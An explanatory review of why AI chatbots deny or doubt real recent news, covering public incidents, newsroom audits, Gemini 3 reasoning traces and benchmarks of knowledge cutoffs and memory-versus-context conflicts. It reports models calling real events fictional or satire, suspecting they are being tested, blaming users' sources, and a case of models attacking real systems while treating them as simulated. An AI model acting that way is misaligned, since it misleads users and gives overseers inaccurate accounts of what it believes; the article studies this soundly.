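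| Perplexity, January 3, 2026 | Part of the product, but the question was flagged | Denial, with the user's sources blamed | Correct in Republic World's test |
| ChatGPT, in Republic World's test | Used for at least one answer | Staleness about Trump; denial of the capture as fictitious | Withdrew the statement about Trump when corrected |

Staleness is rare in this list because newspapers are less likely to report on a chatbot that names last year's minister than on one that tells a user to apologise. Hypothetical treatment may also go unreported, because the doubt sometimes appears only in the reasoning trace.

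Incidents like these show that denial happens in products that millions of people use, including products with search. Typically, the chatbot also explains how the user supposedly came to be mistaken. In both the Bing and the Gemini 3 conversations, the chatbot became more hostile as the user supplied more evidence.

Public incidents cannot show how often chatbots deny real news. Suppose a chatbot wrongly denies a major news story in one conversation out of 10,000. If a million people ask about the story, about 100 will get a denial that they can photograph and post, and the other answers will attract no attention. A chatbot that fails a hundred times as often could produce the same headlines.

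Comparisons between products are just as uncertain, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If each of the four chatbots had a 50% chance of denying Maduro's capture, and Barrett asked each one once, exactly two denials would have been the most likely result, with a probability of 37.5%. The correct answers from Claude and Gemini show that a chatbot could get the story right that morning, but not that those two were more reliable. A single retest is uncertain for the same reason. If ChatGPT still denied the capture in 30% of conversations, the Tow Center would have had a 70% chance of getting a correct answer.

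The causes are also uncertain because companies change their products without notice, and an outsider usually cannot tell which model answered, what its system prompt contained or whether it searched. Karpathy noticed the missing search tool only because he controlled the setting himself.

### Audits of answers about the news

An audit avoids the selection problem by fixing its questions in advance and counting every answer. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a large audit with the BBC, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, each time asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then judged 2,709 answers.

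The reviewers found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources. They found significant accuracy problems in 20%, with rates for the four products ranging from 18% to 22%. They scored accuracy as a whole, so the 20% includes invented quotations and wrong numbers as well as outdated news. The EBU describes outdated information as one of the most common kinds of error. If the reviewers marked every answer that was seriously outdated or denied real news as a significant accuracy problem, such answers made up at most a fifth of the total.

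The clearest examples were outdated answers. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in answers to a broadcaster. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor about a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him. Copilot answered a question about Portugal's latest election with the results of the previous one.

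Search does not always prevent this kind of error. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the study, notes that the source ChatGPT cited for its answer about the pope had the correct name. In another example, Gemini discussed Trump's re-election as a hypothetical possibility months after he had returned to office, although the White House page it cited was accurate.

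Gemini also denied a real event outright in the study. The broadcasters asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, referring to Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, whose planned eight-day mission lasted more than nine months after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that astronauts had not been stuck in space and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. It told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that the idea was a misconception, perhaps based on false news. It also told RTP that no astronauts were currently stranded, which was true by June but did not answer the question.

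The planned total of 2,760 answers implies 23 sets of questions, so Gemini answered this question at most 23 times. Two denials would be at least about 9% of its answers to this one question. The training cutoff does not obviously explain them. The mission began in June 2024, and the BBC says it tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose training text runs to January 2025. If the other two broadcasters received the same version, its training text could have included seven months of coverage of the event it denied.

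The toolkit also records a case in which Perplexity treated missing coverage as a denial. Georgia's public broadcaster had asked it whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about a salute on the broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. This was an error whatever Musk's gesture meant.

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 common and local questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier round of BBC research. Reviewers complained that the assistants filled gaps with explanations when a journalist would have said that the facts were not known.

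A more recent audit had much better results. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 questions from BBC News reports published the same day. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* gives the best scores as 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 95.0% for Grok 4 and 93.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. Three months after Karpathy's session, models from the same Gemini 3 family could answer detailed questions about that day's news with few mistakes.

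These scores are not directly comparable with the EBU's, because Suzgun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about details such as figures and locations. Such questions presuppose that the event happened, so a chatbot that would deny it in open conversation may still pick the right option. Open questions can produce much higher error rates, even with 2026 products. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections.

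To measure denial specifically, auditors would need to ask open questions about real recent events, repeat each question many times and record whether the chatbot searched. They would also need to count "this did not happen" separately from "I cannot confirm this", because a single accuracy score combines the two.

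## Reasoning traces that treat real news as fiction or a test

An audit that scores only answers will miss any doubt the model doesn't express in them. A chatbot that correctly names Jonas Vik as finance minister may have checked the newspaper article's date and source, or it may have assumed the article was satire and played along. Only the reasoning trace shows which happened, and a chatbot that is playing along may get the next question wrong.

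Two users of Google's Gemini 3 have published collections of traces that show this kind of hypothetical treatment.

### A newsletter edited as fiction

Alice Blair writes a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. In November 2025 she asked Gemini 3 to help edit it, then posted parts of the reasoning traces on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in his review of the model, *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* (2025).

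The system prompt correctly gave the date as November 18, 2025. The model treated this as a future date and tried to reconcile it with "real-world (2023-2024) papers". It doubted that GPT-5 was a real model, although OpenAI had released it in August. It then concluded that it had to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date", and turned to the text's flow, clarity and internal consistency.

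Blair received ordinary editing suggestions, which gave no sign that the model had treated the newsletter as fiction. Karpathy suspected an out-of-date system prompt in his session, but that can't explain Blair's case, because Blair's prompt had the right date.

The suggestions may still have been worse than they looked, because an editor who takes a newsletter for fiction checks that it is consistent but has no reason to check that it is true. The model noted that it could not verify GPT-5's test scores and carried on within what it called an "imagined future", where a wrong score would not be an error. There is no evidence that the model missed a wrong score, but Blair could not have told from the suggestions whether it had edited her newsletter as news or as fiction.

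Mowshowitz also quotes a user called Williawa, who saw doubts about the date in a substantial fraction of conversations in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models. Some of those doubts extended to web search results. Blair found that Gemini 3 would search the web to check whether it was in a simulation, and the results often made it more confident that it was.

### Search results taken for satire

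The blogger jefftk (2026) published a second collection, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, on February 12, three months after Gemini 3 Pro's release. He uses several AI models at work and says that trouble accepting recent changes is the error he sees most often from Gemini 3 Pro. He asked it four questions, and it searched the web for each.

| Question | How the model described the material in its trace |
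|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | Articles dated 2026 that mention a second Trump term suggest "alternate reality or satire" |
| Which language models are at the frontier? | GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 are "speculative" models from "fictional projections" |
| Did the vice president host *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House? | The search results are "almost certainly simulated" |
| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | The year 2026 is a fictional setting or a request for predictions, or the system clock is wrong |

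All of the material was real, and GPT-5.2 was one of the models jefftk was using at work. Gemini correctly answered the first question, saying that Pete Hegseth leads the department. According to jefftk, the model nearly always reaches a reasonable answer eventually.

Some of the news the model doubted probably predated its training cutoff. In the trace about the vice president, it called a Trump victory counterfactual, but Trump won the election in November 2024. Even Gemini 2.5, the previous generation, has a cutoff after that date, so Gemini 3's training text very probably includes the result. Thin coverage of the last months before the cutoff could explain part of the disbelief.

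### One trace step by step

The trace about the vice president shows how the model got from search results to a test. JD Vance hosted Charlie Kirk's show from the White House in September 2025, days after a gunman killed Kirk. When jefftk asked about the broadcast, the model reasoned as follows:

1. It put the words "search results" in quotation marks and judged that they were almost certainly simulated. The published excerpt doesn't mention a flaw in any particular article.
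2. It summarised the content as a counterfactual scenario in which Trump wins, Vance is vice-president and an assassin kills Kirk in 2025.
3. It inferred that someone was testing whether it could handle information about the future as if it were real.
4. It noted that the prompt set the current time to February 12, 2026, and took this as further support for the idea of a test.
5. It decided to answer as though the search results described "current reality", and to add a disclaimer only if necessary.

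In step 4, the model used the correct date as evidence against the news. This follows from Bayes' rule if the model is nearly certain that the year is 2024. It would then expect almost no ordinary conversations to show a 2026 date, so a prompt with that date would probably come from a test. As an invented example, suppose the model starts with a 20% chance that it is in a test, and 10% of tests carry a 2026 date. If the model thinks there is only a 1% chance that the year is 2026, it expects 1% of ordinary conversations to show such a date. The date is then 10 times as likely in a test as in an ordinary conversation, which raises the probability of a test from 20% to 71%.

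If the model instead assigns a 40% chance to the year being 2026, the likelihood ratio is 0.25 and the probability of a test falls to 6%. The same date can be evidence for or against a test, depending on what the model assumed before reading it. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so most conversations in its first year of use would take place in 2026, and 40% would have been a conservative estimate.

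The answer was right because of step 5, where the model decided what to say separately from what it took to be true. Unlike in Karpathy's session, it used the search results without believing them.

### Explanations with and without evidence

Blair guesses that the cause is reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. She suspects that Google used so many test-like tasks that the model came to expect a test everywhere. She adds that Google DeepMind left this expectation in place because it would raise the model's scores on real tests. This would be a form of overfitting, in which a model learns habits that suit its training tasks and then applies them where they don't fit.

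There is some evidence that suspicion of tests appears during training. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a search of outputs from the later stages of training, which found at least one in which the model suspected that a long conversation was a test of its memory. When tasks seemed contradictory or impossible, the model sometimes expressed frustration and suggested that its environment might be unrealistic. In one case it wrote, "My trust in reality is fading". These examples do not show that training rewarded such suspicions.

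Other evidence counts against reinforcement learning as the direct cause. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) describes versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that were given supervised fine-tuning after pretraining, but no reinforcement learning. These models behaved much like the released ones on a range of safety tests, and recognised that they were being tested about as often. The study did not measure whether the models doubted the date.

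Reinforcement learning could still be an indirect cause. Google uses other reasoning models to generate the example reasoning for supervised fine-tuning. If one of those models had picked up the habit through reinforcement learning, a new model could copy it from the examples. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), a controlled study of doubts about the date, also points to copied responses, as a later section explains.

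A commenter on jefftk's post wondered whether the cause was training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that a model will follow them. Training a model to resist such attacks might also make it suspicious of any strange document. Google lists several defences against prompt injection for Gemini 3 Pro, but nobody has published evidence that they cause doubts about the news. The explanation also fits Blair's traces poorly, because a model trained to resist hidden instructions should trust the developer's system prompt more than a web page, yet the model doubted the date in the system prompt too.

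Models' awareness of being evaluated is well documented, but it is unclear whether it causes the disbelief or results from it. In one of Google's tests, set on November 22, 2024, the model saw an email timestamp two hours later than the stated time and called it a possible "simulation artifact". The setting was in fact artificial. With real news, a model might distrust the articles because it already suspects a test, or it might distrust them first and then suspect a test to explain why it was shown them. The trace about the vice president follows the second order, but a model doesn't always write down its reasons in the order they influenced it.

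The suspicion does not seem to require surprising news. Blair gave Gemini 3 a casual coding task that needed no web search and asked it how likely it was that it was being evaluated. Its estimates ranged from 10% to 65%. The question itself may have prompted some of the suspicion. The wide range suggests the model had no stable estimate.

The simplest explanation comes from jefftk, who thinks the model starts out convinced that it is 2024 and needs a search to bring it up to date. The traces support this directly, since the model repeatedly described 2025 and 2026 as the future. This is compatible with Blair's explanation, because in the calculation above, a low starting probability that the year is 2026 and a high starting probability of a test both make the model more likely to conclude that it is in a test. Neither account explains how the model acquired those probabilities.

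### Costs when the answer is right

The most obvious problem is wasted reasoning. According to jefftk, Gemini 3 Pro uses a lot of time and tokens (the small units of text a model produces) building hypothetical scenarios. Developers usually pay for the tokens in a trace as well as those in the answer. jefftk does not measure how much is wasted.

Doubt in the hidden reasoning can also lead the model to add a needless disclaimer to its answer. In the trace about the vice president, the model left open whether to add one. A sentence such as "in this scenario, Vance hosted the show" would have implied that a real broadcast was fictional.

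A model may also do a different task from the one the user set. When jefftk asked about surprising events in 2026, the model assumed he wanted a forecast presented as current news and searched for scheduled events to include. An answer written on that assumption could report a cancelled summit or rocket launch as having taken place. The user would have no reason to suspect that the statement was a prediction.

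In 2026, Google DeepMind found that Gemini acted unethically less often when it suspected a trap or safety test, but more often when it suspected a puzzle or simulation. Believing that a setting was contrived therefore did not reliably improve its conduct, although several readers of jefftk's post have joked that a model which always suspects a test will at least behave well. The study did not concern dates, and it found a correlation without proving a cause. If the same pattern holds for doubts about the date, the risk is greatest when a model can send emails or change files, because it might treat real people and records as fictional.

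Google checked Gemini 3 Pro for one harmful effect of this awareness, deliberate underperformance in tests. The researchers found several transcripts in which the model recognised that its environment was artificial, but none in which it underperformed on purpose.

### How much the traces can show

Gemini users see summaries of its reasoning. Blair describes hers as lightly summarised, and jefftk's excerpts have the same polished style, with sentences such as "I've clarified the nature of these 'search results.'" The full thoughts Google published are rougher and more hesitant. In the email example, the model considered that it might have misread the time and then continued on an assumption. A summary could present a possibility the model briefly considered as a firm conclusion.

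Even a complete trace is imperfect evidence of what a model believes. Google rated 99.85% of Gemini 3 Pro's traces as informative about the model's output. It also says that rewards in reinforcement learning ignored the content of the thoughts, apart from length limits and some minor exceptions, so the model had little incentive to write them for an audience. Anthropic is more cautious. After Claude models attacked real systems while writing in their traces that the internet was simulated, it regretted inferring the models' beliefs from those statements alone.

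The traces are also a selected sample. Blair and jefftk published examples because they were strange, and neither counted how many ordinary traces they had seen. The Department of War question was the first jefftk tried for his post, and it produced the doubts at once. This would have been unlikely if only 5% of traces on such questions contained doubts, so the problem was probably not rare for questions about recent changes. It could still be rare for other questions.

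Comparable traces from other model families are scarce. The closest evidence is from May 2026, when sphelps asked several models to treat the conversation as their only information about the world after their training cutoffs (*What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*). They had to list what they could infer, rate their confidence and name the inference they would most like to verify.

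Claude Opus 4.7 answered that the date was around May 9, 2026, with medium-high confidence that this matched the real world, but noted that a test could have a frozen date. Its first choice of what to check was whether the date and product list in its system prompt were fabricated, which it said a single current headline could settle. GPT-5.5's first choice was whether it was really in use as GPT-5.5 and not in a test. When sphelps asked Claude Opus 4.7 the same question in Claude Code, a programming tool, it chose the Linux version number instead.

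The question invited doubt, so these answers don't show how often the models doubt the date unprompted. Claude's reply is also much closer to "I cannot confirm this" than to Gemini's conclusion that real articles were almost certainly simulated. Gemini Pro, which sphelps also tested, began its list by accepting the timestamp and inferring from it that power grids and the internet were still working in mid-2026.

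## Measuring which year and which version of a fact a model holds

According to jefftk, Gemini 3 Pro starts out convinced that it is 2024, but his only evidence is reasoning traces. Other tests measure a model's sense of time without showing it any news or asking it to judge a report.

### The year implied by verb tense

People write "in 1960 there were" but "in 2060 there will be", so the tense after a year shows roughly when someone wrote the sentence. A language model learns this pattern from its training text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses the pattern to find the year that a model treats as the present.

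Researchers gave each model the words "In 1950 there", recorded the probability of each possible next word, and repeated this for every year up to 2050. They counted "was" and "were" as past tense, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. Together, these five words had over 90% of the probability on average. A model's associative current year is the first year for which the present-or-future total is higher than the past-tense total. The numbers below are invented.

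| Start of the sentence | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| In 2021 there | 88% | 7% |
| In 2022 there | 71% | 22% |
| In 2023 there | 52% | 41% |
| In 2024 there | 24% | 69% |
| In 2025 there | 9% | 85% |

The past tense is ahead up to 2023 and behind in 2024, so this model's associative current year is 2024.

The researchers tested 13 base models, which have been trained on general text but not yet trained further as assistants. The associative year matched the year of the training cutoff for four models, was one or two years too early for eight, and was one year too late for one. The average error was 0.85 years, but this figure is coarse because it counts whole calendar years. If the model in the table had a cutoff of December 2023, it would count as a full year off. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only to 0.75 years. More than half of that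 came from one model, OLMo2-7B, which was five years off. Without it, the average error would be under five months.

An older method, from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. It compares a model's perplexity on dated versions of Wikipedia pages and takes the date of the version with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff. For RedPajama, this was in 2019, although the training data included a copy of Wikipedia from 2023. The data also contained many older web crawls.

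On the same 13 models, the perplexity method had an average error of 2.71 years. It was six months off for the five oldest models but between three and just over five years off for the others. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the perplexity method, because it estimates the age of the Wikipedia text a model learned, while the tense test draws on text of every kind. A model could have learned old copies of Wikipedia but much newer journalism.

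The associative year follows the training text closely. The OLMo2 models learn first from a large collection of web pages and then from a smaller, higher-quality selection. Between the two stages, the associative year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted tenses in samples of the training text, and counts of the exact phrase gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. Later training as an assistant barely changed the models' associative year.

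This helps explain why the implied present is close to the cutoff. In a collection that ends in December 2023, texts from earlier years describe 2023 as the future, texts from 2023 describe it as the present, and almost none describe it as the past.

### Other ways of asking for the year

Changing the wording of the tense test made little difference. Six other sentence openings gave a similar shift from past to present, as did 12 sentences with the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019".

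Tests based on events did not work. The researchers wrote 29 openings that named an event but not its year, such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to the 2028 games. The OLMo2 models favoured the past tense even for future events.

The researchers also asked for the most recent example of 18 recurring things, including the Nobel laureates and the host of the Winter Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for only 4% of the prompts, a real but older answer for 81%, and an invented one for 15%. A model can therefore use verb tenses as if it were 2023 and still name a much older winner as the latest.

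Asking directly for the year gives a third result. Before assistant training, the OLMo2 models gave different years for different wordings, with averages between 2011 and 2016. After supervised fine-tuning, they answered 2023 to all ten wordings. The fine-tuning examples largely determined this answer. When the researchers added 200 to every year in those examples, the smaller model answered 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

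A chatbot that gives the right date when asked may therefore still write as if that year were in the future. Telling a model the date affects the two measures differently, as discussed in a later section.

### Where knowledge of events ends

The tense test needs next-word probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their chatbots. Pęzik and colleagues instead estimate a cutoff from a model's answers. For LLMLagBench, they sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions, and selected 1,713 by hand. They looked for questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. This gave them about seven questions for each week of news.

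Each model answered all the questions from memory and could reply "I don't know". Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the correct one. An algorithm then looked for dates when the average score changed abruptly. Suppose a model averages 1.7 for 200 weeks and 0.1 for the next 40. A break after week 200 explains almost all of that difference, and the algorithm adds another break only if the improvement in fit outweighs a fixed penalty.

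Some models have more than one break. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024 and 0.05 after that. The table compares the last break with the developer's stated cutoff and the date the model gave when asked.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Last measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
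| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | January 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | June 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

For 22 models, the developer states a single cutoff. The last drop came before that date for 16 of them, in the same month for three, and later for three. The median drop came three months before the stated cutoff. Because a model can know about events after its stated cutoff, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* treats the release date as the only firm upper limit on what the model knows, although a developer can put newer facts in the system prompt.

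The models' own answers were less accurate. Of the same 22 models, 16 gave a date earlier than the stated cutoff and the other six gave the stated date. Those six included all four Llama models, whose measured drops came three to nine months before the date they gave. They may have learned the official date during later training, in which case their answers don't show what they can recall.

The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash may help explain Gemini's denial about the NASA astronauts in the EBU audit. Their mission began in the same month as the measured drop, and the model declined to answer 99% of the questions about the period after it. If the broadcasters' answers came from this version, it could recall very little from the time of the astronauts' long stay, despite its later official cutoff.

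A drop can have causes other than missing knowledge. Developers can train a model to decline questions about recent events, even when it has learned something about them. The questions may also become harder from one period to the next. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's first drop could mark the end of an early stage of training. However, 13 of the 35 models they tested have a drop in February 2023, and those 13 come from nine developers. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same month, so a change in the questions or in the web text they all use is a more likely cause.

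LLMLagBench also doesn't count denials separately. One of its questions asks for the date of the boxer George Foreman's death, which was in March 2025. The researchers say a model could answer that he is still alive, and the scoring model might accept this. They mention this as a source of error in the scores, but the answer would also be a denial of a real death.

### Knowing a fact and claiming to know it

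Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared what models know with what they claim to know. They used 2,226 dated facts about the United States, including inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions. For example, they asked for the US inflation rate in June 2023 and offered four values. In a second version of the question, they listed each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value".

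The main score leaves out numbers that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. GPT-5 answered 76% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with about 27% for guessing, but it claimed to know the answer for only 38% of the full set. It chose the right value for 61% of the facts it said it did not know. A chatbot may therefore have learned about an event even if it says it has no information about it.

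Llama 3.3 70B made the opposite error. Its accuracy fell to chance for events after mid-2021, but it still indicated that it had knowledge of events until early 2023. This overconfidence can contribute to denial, because a model that overestimates its knowledge of a period will give too much weight to having no record of an event.

The two benchmarks give knowledge cutoffs about two years apart for this model, since Pęzik and colleagues measured its last drop in September 2023. The likely reason is the choice of questions. Newspapers and websites repeat the outcome of a major news story many times, but few texts mention the exact value of a currency in a particular month. A measured cutoff therefore applies only to the kind of fact tested.

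Knowledge also tends to fade over several months rather than stop on one date. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by using 200 financial questions for each month and fitting a line that starts level, slopes down and then levels off. It reports the months when the decline begins and ends.

### When a model has learned both versions

Suppose Jonas Vik replaced Anna Berg a year before the cutoff instead of four months after it. The training text then contains many mentions of Minister Berg and some of Minister Vik. If the model answers "Anna Berg", it may never have learned about Vik, or it may have learned both names and given the older one.

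Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tried to separate these cases. They define a parametric temporal conflict by two conditions:

- When the question has no date, the model gives the older answer a higher probability than the newer one.
- When the question specifies a date after the change, the model gives the newer answer a much higher probability than the older one.

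For example, the model favours Berg for "Who is the finance minister?" and Vik for "As of June 2024, who was the finance minister?"

A model could meet both conditions by chance with two names it barely knows, so the researchers added a filter. Names usually consist of several tokens, so the filter averages the log probabilities of a name's tokens as a reply to the dated question. The newer name passes if this average is at least −3, or a typical probability of about 5% per token. A name with two tokens at 20% and 2% would pass, because their geometric mean is about 6%.

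The test used 8,746 changes of office from Wikidata, a public database. The changes took place between 2010 and 2024 and involved heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and sports coaches. The researchers ran the test on four base models and calculated what share of the records that passed the filter had a conflict.

| Model | Records with a conflict, after the filter |
|---|---|
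| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 4.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3% |

Heads of state had the highest rates, between 6.6% and 23.5% depending on the model. This may be because models are more likely to have learned both names for such a prominent post. Adding a date to the start of the question made the models give the newer name in 61% to 81% of the conflict cases.

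These cases are a minority of the outdated answers. Each of the four models favoured the older name in about 4,700 records, or 53% to 54% of the full set. Llama had a conflict in 596 of those records, about one in eight, and the smaller Qwen model in 101, about one in 50. In many of the remaining cases the model probably knew neither name well, since a model choosing at random would pick the older name half the time.

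The rates also depend on comparing two names supplied in advance. When the models wrote freely, they often produced definitions or other text without a name, and none of the methods reliably produced the newer name.

### What activation patching located

A model processes text in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into new numbers. Activation patching copies some of those numbers from one run of the model into another to see whether they change the result.

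Hossain and colleagues ran each model on the plain question and on the dated one. They then repeated the plain run, but replaced the last token's activations at one layer with those from the dated run. At the most effective layer, this changed the answer from the older name to the newer one in 72% to 85% of the conflict cases. The same replacement at an early layer changed it in at most 9%.

The effective layers were in the upper part of each model. In both Qwen models they were among the last seven of 28, but in Mistral they covered almost half of the network. By the upper layers, a model has largely chosen its answer, so copying numbers from the dated run may simply transfer the newer name. The result shows where the date has already affected the answer, but not where the model stores its preference for the older name.

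A second experiment supports this more cautious reading. The researchers calculated the average difference between the dated and plain runs and added it to the plain run. This worked at least as well at an early layer as at the layer where patching worked best. Across all the conflict cases, adding the average difference changed 29% to 62% of the answers, while a random change of the same size altered 18% to 31%. The direction of the change therefore matters, but many answers must have been close to a tie if a random change could reverse them.

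The researchers could not turn this into a practical warning. The detector they trained to recognise conflicts from a model's internal numbers scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### From an outdated answer to a rejected report

Some outdated answers therefore come from models that have learned the newer fact but still favour the older one. This could be true of Gemini 3, whose trace about the vice president described Trump's 2024 election victory as counterfactual although the training text very probably included it. The model may have learned the result and still favoured the larger amount of text from before the election. Nobody has run the test on Gemini 3.

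The same explanation cannot apply to an event after the cutoff, because the weights contain no newer answer to recover. A conflict between two remembered facts also differs from a conflict between memory and a document. A model that favours Berg over Vik from memory might switch to Vik when given a newspaper article about him.

A link between the year a model implies and its denial of real events is plausible but untested. van Adrichem and colleagues mention Karpathy's session with Gemini 3 as an example of the trouble a wrong sense of time can cause, but they only had models complete sentences and answer questions about the year. A model that writes "in 2026 there will be" could still accept an article from 2026 as real, and one that has the right year could reject the article because it distrusts the source.

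## Datasets of real updates and datasets of invented changes

To test how a model treats a report that contradicts its memory, researchers need many such reports and must know which are true. They can create false reports by altering true texts, or collect true reports of facts that really changed. Accepting the report is a mistake in the first case but correct in the second, so the same acceptance rate means different things on the two kinds of dataset.

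*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) follows a common practice and divides knowledge conflicts into three kinds: those between memory and context, between documents in the context, and between two things a model remembers. Hossain and colleagues collected changes of office but included no passages with them, so their data test only the third kind.

### Swapping one name for another

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, built false passages by entity substitution, which replaces the answer to a question with another name, date or number. It works as follows:

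1. The researchers take a question and a passage that answers it. For "Who did US fight in world war 1?", the passage reports that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917.
2. Software classifies the answer as a person, place, organisation, date or number. Germany is a place.
3. The software picks another place at random from the answers to other questions, in this case Taiwan, and replaces every mention of Germany.
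4. The model reads that the United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917, and answers the question.

The researchers recorded whether the model gave the original answer, the substitute or something else. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage. Their main score, the memorization ratio, is the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substitute answers. If a model gives the original answer, "Germany", 20 times, the substitute, "Taiwan", 50 times and something else 30 times, its ratio is 20/70, or 29%.

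Longpre and colleagues wanted the model to answer "Taiwan" because they were studying systems that should take their answers from retrieved documents. Their models were versions of Google's early T5. One trained on general search questions still gave the original answer for up to 20% of the altered passages, and one trained on news questions did so for up to 75%. Larger models relied more on memory. On questions similar to their training data, the share of original answers rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

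The method takes little effort and works on thousands of passages, but it can produce absurd results. The researchers judged 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, but they checked only grammar, and the sentence about Taiwan is grammatical. In a deliberately nonsensical variant, they replaced answers with the wrong type of thing, for example putting a person's name where a date belonged. They accepted that a model might have good reason to doubt those passages. A model might also have good reason to doubt many of the ordinary substitutions.

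### Writing coherent counter-evidence

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models were rejecting altered passages because the passages made no sense. In one of their examples, a substitution turns London into the capital of the USA, but the sentence still mentions the Washington Monument. They had a model write complete false passages instead:

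1. They asked the model under test a question without documents, such as who is chief scientist of Google DeepMind. It answered "Demis Hassabis" and wrote a paragraph of supporting background.
2. They changed the answer to Jeff Dean and had ChatGPT write a new paragraph to support it.
3. A separate program checked that each paragraph supported its answer.
4. They showed the model its own paragraph and repeated the question. If its answer changed, they dropped the question, because the model had not held its first answer firmly.

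The model then chose between its remembered answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain". When Xie and colleagues used simple substitutions, models such as GPT-4 mostly kept their remembered answers. With two coherent opposing passages, the memorization ratio was 8.9% for GPT-4 and 3.7% for ChatGPT. How often the same models kept their remembered answers therefore depended on how well the false passage was written.

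These models are more than three years old, but newer ones also accept coherent false passages. The models that Lai and Huang tested, including GPT-5.1, repeated most of the planted answers about post-cutoff events.

Xie and colleagues also gave the models evidence for both answers. When each answer had one supporting passage, GPT-4's ratio rose to 65%, and for the most popular subjects it reached about 80%. A web search after a change of office often returns old pages alongside new ones, and the old pages could strengthen a model's old answer in the same way.

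Some of the opposing passages were true, because Xie and colleagues kept questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory. On one of the two question sets, ChatGPT got about as many wrong as right. When one model named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, the opposing passage correctly named Otto Preminger. The memorization ratio counts a model that corrects its mistake by accepting this passage the same way as one that makes a mistake by accepting the passage about Jeff Dean.

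### Real documents that correct a wrong answer

*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) used only true passages. The researchers had each model answer questions from memory, kept the questions it got wrong, and asked them again with a real document that contained the right answer. For example, a model answered that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, and the researchers gave it a biographical passage saying that he contracted cholera.

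The models kept their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. On average, Llama 2 7B changed to the right answer 77% of the time, changed to another wrong answer 21% of the time and kept its original answer 1.6% of the time. Kortukov and colleagues concluded that models ignoring retrieved documents "is not a significant practical problem".

That conclusion does not extend to news, because the documents, though real, described facts that had not changed. Tesla's illness has been the same since 1873, so the model's answer of malaria was probably a weak memory or a guess. By contrast, a model that still names last year's finance minister learned a fact that was correct at the time and probably read it many times. The prompt also told the models to extract the answer from the context, which left them little room to dispute it.

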